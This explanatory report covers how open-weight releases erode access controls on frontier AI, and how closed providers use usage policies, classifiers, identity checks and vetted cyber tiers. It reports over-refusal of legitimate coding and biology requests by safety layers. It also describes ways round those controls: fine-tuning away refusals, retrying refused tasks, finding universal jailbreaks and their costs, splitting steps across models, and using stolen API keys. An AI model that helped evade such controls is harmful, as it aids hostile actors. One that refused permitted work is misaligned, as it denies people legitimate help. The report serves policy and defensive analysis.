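# How far open-weight models weaken the access controls on frontier AI

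## What is an open-weight model, and what control does its maker give up?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers that its developer adjusted during training until the model gave useful answers. Large models have billions or trillions of weights. The software that runs them is standard and mostly free, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, on servers that it owns or rents. Customers use the model through a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to those servers and receive answers.

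Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. Lambert's (2026) lecture *Open Language Models* includes a timeline of open-weight models that starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Its 2026 entries all come from two Chinese labs, Z.AI (also called Zhipu) and Moonshot AI. In Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which compared the field on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, had been released two days earlier.

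People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. An open-source model would also come with its training data and code, so that others could rebuild it. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supplies the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The difference hardly matters for access control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model, and that the labs publish them.

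### One request by two routes

Suppose someone working for a foreign intelligence service wants an exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw in a mail server to break into it.

To ask a closed model, this person first needs an account. The provider may want a payment card, a phone number or proof of identity, and it may turn away customers from certain countries. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that ties it to the account. A classifier, a separate model that looks for signs of dangerous use, may scan the request on the provider's servers and block it. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests (refusal training). If the model answers, a classifier may scan the answer too and cut it off. The provider can also keep a record, and its staff may close the account after a run of such requests over several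 weeks.

A safeguard is any measure intended to stop a model from helping someone do harm. It can be built into the weights, added to the systems around the model, or applied to the customer's account.

Moonshot encountered these safeguards as a customer when it compared its Kimi K3 with American models on its own set of 80 coding tasks, some of which involved cybersecurity. According to Moonshot AI's information page for the model, *Kimi K3*, the safeguards affected two of the American models. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and triggered a "fallback", in which the service downgrades to another model, on 13 more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 under its "cyber guard". Because these were coding tests rather than attacks, the figures also give an idea of how much such safeguards hinder ordinary programmers.

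System-level safeguards are separate from the weights, and a provider can switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test models, compared Kimi K3's hacking abilities with those of closed American models. TechInformed reports that the closed models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, while the versions on public sale have them enabled. The testers needed the providers' cooperation for this, but someone who has a model's weights can run it without such safeguards and without anyone's cooperation.

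Our intelligence officer's other option is to download K3 and self-host it, which means running it on hardware that its developer does not control. A common way to do this is with the free program vLLM. The sample code in vLLM's instructions for the model, *Kimi K3*, sends requests to "localhost", the operator's own machine, and has the word "EMPTY" where the API key would go. vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a tool written for OpenAI's service needs little more than a new address. The developer has no account to close, no classifier scans the traffic unless the operator installs one, and any record stays with the operator.

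The only safeguards that come with a downloaded model are those trained into its weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, in this case examples of compliance. AISI's testers did not need to fine-tune the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. It occasionally refused their hacking tasks, mostly those that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. A provider monitoring its own service can detect repeated attempts at a refused task, but it cannot see attempts made on a private machine.

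CAISI found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but added that people who host a model themselves can bypass such safeguards, however robust they are. A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights.

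### Why a release is final

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field. It deserves some attention because Z.AI, which publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

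Weights are files, so their maker can't recall them once people have downloaded them. Kimi K3's take up about 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit office connection can move in a little over three hours. If Moonshot deleted them from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, existing copies would still work and their owners could still share them. The same holds for altered copies. One person with the skill to strip out a model's refusals can publish the result for people who lack that skill.

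The developer also loses the ability to fix flaws for every user. When a closed provider finds that a certain wording defeats its classifier, it can fix the classifier for all customers at once. A corrected open-weight model helps only where people choose to install it, and a hostile user will keep the old one. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or trace abuse back to its source. It also cannot rely on hidden marks in generated text or images, since an operator can remove them. Tse and colleagues concede that a closed provider's view is limited too, since it sees requests and answers but not what customers later do with the answers.

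The maker's remaining control is the licence, which works only on people who can be sued or shamed. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though its terms forbade military use.

There are also good reasons to publish weights. AISI notes that users can keep their data on their own premises, adapt the model to their work, and build on a model that no provider can alter or withdraw. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Defenders can search their own systems for flaws without sending the details to an outside company. Open-weight models can also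 be cheaper. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists a million tokens (word fragments) of output at $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $50 from Claude Fable 5.

### What it takes to run a copy

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot publishes them in a format that spends 4 bits, or half a byte, on each, which gives

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

For the model to answer at a useful speed, the accelerators (the specialised chips that do the calculation) have to hold all 1,400 gigabytes of weights in their own fast memory. These chips have commonly had 80 gigabytes each, so the weights alone need at least 18 of them (1,400 / 80 = 17.5). The true number is slightly higher, because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and the model needs working memory for the text it is processing.

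K3 has a design called a mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into 896 parts and uses 16 of them for each token. Each step therefore uses only about 104 billion weights. This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may use different parts.

Newer chips hold more, and vLLM lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300s or eight AMD MI350Xs or MI355Xs. It recommends several machines for a service with real traffic. Dell lists its XE9780 server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Hardware of this class probably costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a ministry can afford but a hobbyist can't. vLLM also links to a version of K3 for Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so a buyer cut off from Nvidia and AMD by American export rules has at least one other supplier to try.

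The arithmetic for K3.1 Pro is the same, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page gives the same 2.8 trillion. Smaller models need far less:

| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits each | 80 GB chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 375 billion | 188 GB | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |

Smaller models can still be capable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the 375-billion-parameter version ranked first or second among open-weight models on most coding tests and most tests of multi-step tool use when it was released, though it did worse on advanced science. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would fit on a good gaming graphics card at this precision. AIAIAI.FYI relays a count of more than 13,000 likes for it on Hugging Face in its first month.

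Users don't have to own the chips, either. They can rent them by the hour from a cloud company, which knows who is paying but has no routine reason to read what passes through a customer's machine. Other companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access, as NVIDIA does with Kimi K3. These hosts can check identities and add their own classifiers, so they have some of the control that the model's maker gave up, but a customer whom one host turns away can try another.

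Even though the model is open-weight, requests made through Moonshot's own API go to the company's servers, and Moonshot can log them, filter them and ban the sender. At first, there may be no way to use a new model except through Moonshot's services. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offered the model through the company's apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, so K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model for up to twelve days. The first government test of K3 took place during a similar gap. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the release date and 27 July as the deadline for the weights. The API is cheap, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. A foreign spy service that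 uses the API avoids the American labs' controls, but lets a Chinese company see its requests.

### Who the controls are meant to stop

How much this matters depends on the adversary. China is the clearest case of a major power with its own labs. Its agencies could presumably obtain Kimi K3 from Moonshot even if the weights were private, so publication gives them little. They lack the best closed American models. To use those directly, they have to get past the access controls, but a Chinese lab can also copy some of their ability through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Distillation requires a large number of answers but no access to the closed weights, which is one reason American labs care who holds an account. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's relative weakness at writing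 exploits. This is conjecture, but it would fit with the fact that closed services block many answers about hacking, and a copy can learn only from the answers its makers collect.

A state without strong labs, such as North Korea or Iran, cannot train a comparable model, and American providers do not want it as a customer. Open weights give it such a model, and nobody can revoke its access. A government can afford the hardware to run one private copy, even if sanctions make the chips slow and expensive to get. Russia falls between these states and those with strong labs, since it has labs of its own but none near the frontier.

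Governments also work through contractors and proxies, such as hacking firms, propaganda shops and criminal groups. Many of these could not justify a server for K3, so they are more likely to rent one, use a host or settle for a smaller model, unless their sponsor lends them a machine. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because both running and fine-tuning such models take serious computing power and expertise. That seems right for K3, but it is less reassuring when those actors are the ones a government worries about most.

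The usual measure for comparing these cases is marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For a Chinese agency, the marginal risk of publishing K3's weights is close to zero. For a state without labs, it is the additional harm the state could do with K3 compared with the best option it had before the release, which might be an older open-weight model, a closed model used through a false account, or a hired expert.

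Much of the dispute over open weights is about that baseline. Compared with the last open release, each new one adds only a few months of progress, so its marginal risk looks small. But earlier releases set the baseline, so many small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless. Tse and colleagues do not settle the dispute, but they say developers should set the capability level that triggers extra caution lower for an open release than for a closed one, because after publication no account check or central classifier remains to limit the harm from a mistake.

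## What do usage policies and API safeguards do to stop a state-backed user?

A closed provider's controls start with a document. Everyone who uses its models agrees to a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of those from the big American providers. The policy tracker ConductAtlas dates its latest version to 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. A hostile government is most likely to want help with four activities, and the companies forbid the following:

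| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's permission; malware; denial-of-service attacks | Malicious or abusive cyber activity; breaching another's system | Content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of services |
| Weapons | Designing, making or testing any weapon; software for targeting or fire control | Developing, procuring or using any weapon | No clause that names weapons; bans on violence, terrorism and illegal goods |
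| Surveillance | Tracking people without consent; facial recognition; predictive policing; censorship for a government | Monitoring or profiling people without authorisation; live biometric identification in public | Tracking or monitoring people without consent |
| Influence operations | Fake personas and news outlets; hidden sponsors; planting material for search engines and AI systems to pick up | Election interference; political campaigning of any kind; deceit and impersonation | Impersonation; misleading claims about democratic processes |

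The differences matter most in borderline cases. Someone who asks for a bomb recipe breaks all three policies, but an army engineer who wants better software for aiming artillery clearly breaks only Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's rules on influence operations most closely match what state propagandists do, since they cover networks of outlets that falsely appear independent.

OpenAI also prohibits using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes without its approval, so a foreign intelligence officer breaks the policy even by asking ChatGPT to summarise a newspaper for the office. Anthropic's prohibitions mostly concern what people do with the model, and it reserves the right to agree different terms with some government customers. It excludes whole countries through a separate policy on supported regions.

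Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describes the terms as a contract with the user and makes the usage policy part of it. The threat of a contract claim does little to deter a hacker on a government's payroll, who is already breaking the criminal law of the target's country and whom no American company could usefully sue. The policy is more useful as grounds for Anthropic to warn customers it suspects of breaking the rules, or to slow, suspend or terminate their access. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes notices to the user and, after repeated violations, possible restrictions on the whole Google account.

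Some of the most useful clauses cover account misuse rather than weapons or hacking. Anthropic forbids customers to run several accounts to avoid detection, return under a new account after a ban, or resell access without permission. An investigator can often establish these violations from account records, so the provider doesn't have to prove that a customer works for a foreign ministry, which is much harder.

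### From refusal to ban

Providers layer several safeguards because each sometimes fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence in depth in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such set in unusual detail. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

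The first safeguard is refusal training, which now includes practice on harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to operate under a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher-risk, in which the model refuses most security work that has both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use techniques meant to get a model to help despite its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, although half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

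Even so, about one request in twelve got through, and an attacker can try again. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers with ten tries could bypass safeguards about half the time on models released up to mid-2025.

OpenAI screens every conversation with classifiers in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the text concerns a dangerous field, such as hacking or biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assesses what kind of help the answer would give and blocks it if that help is too dangerous. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes an answer. When these resemble a pattern that tends to come before harmful content, the service pauses the answer and runs another check to decide whether to continue.

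Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were independent. In practice, a well-disguised request may get past both. In biology, OpenAI tries to reduce these shared failures by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

The first two safeguards run while the user waits, but the third is a slower review of the account. OpenAI's automated systems examine accounts that pass certain risk thresholds, and staff review some of them by hand. OpenAI can act on a worrying pattern of requests even if each one was permissible, for instance when a customer keeps trying to chain exploits together. It can then increase monitoring, block more kinds of request, ask the customer to apply for vetted access, or withdraw access to the model's most dangerous abilities. In the worst cases it suspends or bans the account.

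After a provider bans an account, the people behind it can open another, though this takes time and perhaps a new set of false documents. They also learn from the ban that someone noticed them. The provider can use what it learned about their methods to recognise them when they return.

A provider can also warn others, which matters because a customer who loses access at one company can go to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some by suspected state groups. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other firms where appropriate, and it published the names of malware that one Russian espionage group used. Among the cases it reports, Anthropic found misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in only one, which involved distillation. That is mildly encouraging,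 but a provider can only count the misuse it detects, and skilled users of the strongest models may be the hardest to detect.

### Two people, one request

Suppose two people each give a model the same mail-server code and ask it to find a flaw and write a program that proves an attacker could exploit it. One works for the company that makes the server and needs the proof to persuade a manager that the repair is urgent. The other is the intelligence officer from the earlier example.

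Usage policies are hard to enforce on dual-use requests, where the same help could serve a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's policy permits security research that the system's owner has authorised, but forbids the same work without that authorisation. Nothing in the code shows whether the owner has agreed, and anyone can claim to have permission. If a provider answers both kinds of request, it helps attackers prepare, but refusing both leaves flaws open for longer.

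OpenAI chose to be strict with Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the model with ordinary access completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. The model was equally skilled in both cases, but OpenAI was willing to assume more about customers with Daybreak Blue access.

OpenAI warned before the launch that its strict safeguards would sometimes also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

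A better classifier would help less than one might expect, because hostile users are so rare. The following numbers are invented. A provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

Hostile conversations flagged: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

Ordinary conversations flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Of roughly 10,010 flags, about 10 are real. If the provider blocks every flagged conversation, it interrupts 10,000 harmless ones to stop 10. If its staff spend five minutes on each flag, the review takes more than 800 hours. For half of the flags to be real, the share of harmless conversations that get flagged would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million.

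An account's history improves these odds. If false flags were independent, an ordinary customer with 50 conversations in a month would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting three or more, whereas someone running a hacking campaign could collect dozens of flags. But false flags aren't independent. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, would set off the classifier every working day. An account's history is therefore good for separating people who work on hacking from people who don't, but much worse for separating attackers from legitimate testers.

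This is another reason labs want to know who is asking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that identity checks let the provider set aside 99% of the ordinary conversations as coming from trusted customers. About 100,000 conversations remain, including all 10 hostile ones. The same classifier now produces about 100 false flags, so roughly one flag in eleven is real. A small team could handle that workload. This assumes that no hostile user has passed the identity check, and a government that can issue its own passports is better placed than most to pass it.

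### How the safeguards hold up in tests

Outside testers have been attacking closed models for several years, usually with the providers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of this work. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it tested. The answers its testers obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards.

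AISI compared how long it took to jailbreak two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the earlier model. The later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, and AISI expected that a novice would need far longer. The difference came from the work companies had put into their defences. AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

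Both of those times are for biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Davies (2025) gave times of about five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful content. A state that wanted help with hacking or propaganda would probably have met the weaker defences at that time. OpenAI's later work on Astra suggests that at least one company has since given hacking more attention.

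Attackers have also improved. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Requiring seven hours of an expert's time is a useful barrier when such experts are scarce, but a weaker one if software can do part of the work.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four closed models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack, and in July it ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding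 one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, it was $58 for every field in the test and $24 for hacking alone.

These sums are better evidence about criminals and amateurs than about governments, since $14,000 is trivial for an intelligence service. FAR.AI also based its main figures on a low-effort attacker and held some attacks back. With expert help, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold. The spread between the models is more relevant to governments, because a state-backed user can pick the provider with the weakest safeguards. Strong defences at Anthropic and OpenAI then protect only the abilities that models with weaker defences lack.

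The best evidence on the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, comes from tests that OpenAI arranged. Four private firms tried to jailbreak the model, with more information than ordinary customers get, including which safeguard had stopped them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which required that a jailbreak unlock forbidden help and leave the model's hacking skill largely intact. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it says it has added defences against them. One part of its automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. OpenAI still thinks that any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks.

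SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%, so the safeguards improved partly by blocking more of biologists' legitimate requests. All these results deserve some weight, but OpenAI set the criteria for the jailbreak tests and published the results itself.

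AISI and FAR.AI measured the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but a spy service would also have to keep using it, perhaps for weeks, without an account review ending the work. OpenAI relies on this difficulty in biology, where it worries less about a single bad answer because someone making a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help. The argument is weaker for hacking, where one working exploit can be enough to get into a network, although a long espionage campaign takes many more steps.

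AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but thinks strong ones can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that an ability exists and attackers can't yet use it cheaply. That period is presumably shorter for a well-funded state than for other attackers.

### What the provider cannot see

Most of these measures require the provider to see the traffic, but it often sees only part of it. Companies can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that host other firms' models. Under Anthropic's service terms, Anthropic does not normally have access to these customers' prompts or Claude's responses. Amazon or Google may be able to monitor them instead, but they know less than Anthropic about how people misuse Claude.

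Some business customers also have contracts under which the provider stores none of their requests or answers. A classifier can still scan each message as it passes through, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later has much less to read. OpenAI also says that some API requests carry no lasting identifier, so one of its monitors cannot join them into a full conversation or pause it automatically. That monitor looks for a model exceeding its user's instructions rather than for hostile users, but any system that needs to connect a series of requests would have the same problem.

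Resellers make individual users harder to identify. When a company builds a product on a model, or sells access to it, the provider may see only one customer even if thousands of people use the service. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest. Honest firms have good reason to do this, but a reseller that makes its money from users in excluded countries has an incentive to send false identifiers or none. Since November 2026 OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, and Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, but both companies can enforce these rules only against resellers they detect.

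An intruder can also use a legitimate customer's account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an API key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests appeared in the provider's records as the victim's. Identity checks would not have caught this, because the account's owner was genuine, but a sudden change in the account's activity might have revealed it.

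A provider's safeguards can't catch work that never reaches the provider. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who spread steps over several sessions, accounts and tools, so that each step looks acceptable and only the combination is harmful. OpenAI can try to link accounts on its own service, but it can't see what the same person asks a competitor's model unless the competitor shares that information. A spy service with its own copy of Kimi K3 could use it for the steps Astra would refuse and send OpenAI only the harmless ones.

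## How do labs find out who their customers are?

A provider learns something about every customer without asking for documents. A payment card has an issuing bank and a billing address, and a phone number has a country code. Each request comes from an IP address, which identifies an internet connection and usually reveals its rough location. These signals are easy to collect but also easy to fake. For example, someone in Moscow can route traffic through a rented server in Amsterdam and pay with a card belonging to a cousin in Yerevan.

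Banks go further and verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a process called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. AI companies have introduced such checks in stages since 2025, mostly for access to their more dangerous models.

Location signals also help providers enforce country bans. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API. The list excludes China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, but includes Afghanistan, Libya and Yemen. OpenAI may block an account that uses the API or offers access to it in an unlisted place.

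Checking a customer's location against a country list doesn't show whom the customer works for. A company from an excluded country can open an office in a permitted one and sign up from there. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were used this way.

### Who owns the customer

Anthropic closed that route, at least on paper, in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation, wherever it operates, whose owners control it from an unsupported region. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

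The broader wording about control matters when ownership runs through several layers. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a Singapore firm, its indirect share of the firm is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels.

Anthropic's reason for the rule is that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of that size suggests the rule mostly affected ordinary businesses that had been paying openly.

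Checking who owns a customer works best when the shareholders are public, as with the foreign subsidiary of a listed Chinese company. Many company registers don't show who ultimately controls the shares, and a ministry that wants to stay hidden can ask a private citizen of a third country to hold them.

### Documents and faces

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. To use its more advanced models through the API, someone at the organisation had to present a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out to IT Brew (2025) that this verified the organisation and not its individual users. Once an organisation is verified, anyone with its API key can use the models, including an outsider who has copied the key.

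OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out the current rules, which are stricter. OpenAI can ask for a business's legal name, address and tax or registration number, along with proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it, and can check these details against official records. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation.

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, TechRadar reported. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the customer photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots, digital IDs or employee badges. Someone who represents an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. The request can appear when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of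 a safety or compliance check.

The selfie makes a stolen scan of someone's passport much less useful. It also ties the account to a face, so someone Anthropic bans needs another person's face and ID to come back. This obstacle grows with the number of accounts, from small for a group that uses three to serious for one that uses thousands.

### OpenAI's vetted tiers

An identity document establishes a person's name, but OpenAI also wants to know what the person does for a living before it lets a model help them with serious hacking work.

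OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for hacking. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the scheme as an answer to the dual-use problem, in which attackers and defenders ask for the same help. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals in security work, and teams that wanted more access could ask to join an invite-only programme.

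In April OpenAI announced that it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse less and to be better at binary reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code). Because the model was more permissive, OpenAI gave it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also warns that customers may face limits if OpenAI does not store their requests or if they come through another company's platform, since OpenAI can see less of what they are doing.

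The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak, and in August OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers that The Stack described at their launch. OpenAI's help page set out the following access in late November:

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, companies and governments | Businesses and other organisations only |
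| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

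OpenAI used Blue access for the test in which Astra completed 92% of the exploit tasks. By late November, a Blue member could get this more helpful version of Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval.

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI weighs this against the risk and considers how much the applicant could improve security for others. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. An approved organisation must then turn on access for particular staff or projects, and may use it only on systems it owns or has permission to test. Some safeguards stay in place even for Red members.

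OpenAI has also made the accounts harder to steal. From 1 June 2026, individuals with access to its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, according to Biometric Update's *Yubico touts proven security protection for OpenAI trusted access program*. OpenAI then added a requirement for a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that cannot leave it, so a fake login page cannot capture the secret. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave 1 September as the start date, while OpenAI's help page gives existing members until 1 October. A passkey saved on a phone does not meet the requirement. Members who turn off Advanced Account Security can lose their access, and then have to verify their identity again and reapply.

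According to an article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind their standard, such keys make a compromised account harder and more expensive to resell. This seems right for individuals' accounts, but organisations join by a separate process, and their software usually identifies itself with an API key, which a thief can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered, so a thief would also need access to the customer's network.

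The Lithuanian version of OpenAI's application form, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, also sets contract terms. Under these terms, a false statement is a serious breach, and most customers must cover what OpenAI owes to others if someone misuses their access. OpenAI acknowledges in the form that it doesn't expect these measures to stop all misuse.

The vetting has already gone wrong at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts the fault affected, and told their owners to apply again. It has not said whether any of those accounts belonged to people who should have failed verification.

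### Hand-picked customers at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic instead chose the customers for Claude Mythos Preview itself. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make it generally available (Fortune, 2026). Access went through Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June these partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

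If a lab gives access only to well-known companies it picks itself, there is no application form for a spy to lie on, and the remaining risks are a bad employee or a break-in at one of those companies. But hand-picking leaves out most of the people who have systems to defend, such as a small hospital or someone who maintains a widely used piece of free software alone. OpenAI made this objection in April, when it wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

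The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page invites security teams and life scientists to apply for access through two verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. By default, users of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

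Google's restrictions have been shorter. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that in July Google reserved a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners without publishing how it selected them. In September Google announced the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as limited access to Google's cyber defence tools for governments and trusted partners.

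Google then used Fairwind for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it released to selected defenders on 28 October. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that the programme has more than 650 partners and strict terms. Applicants go through a background check, and only their internal security teams may use the tools. Logins must be phishing-resistant, and partners must log use and may not share access. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses on 10 November.

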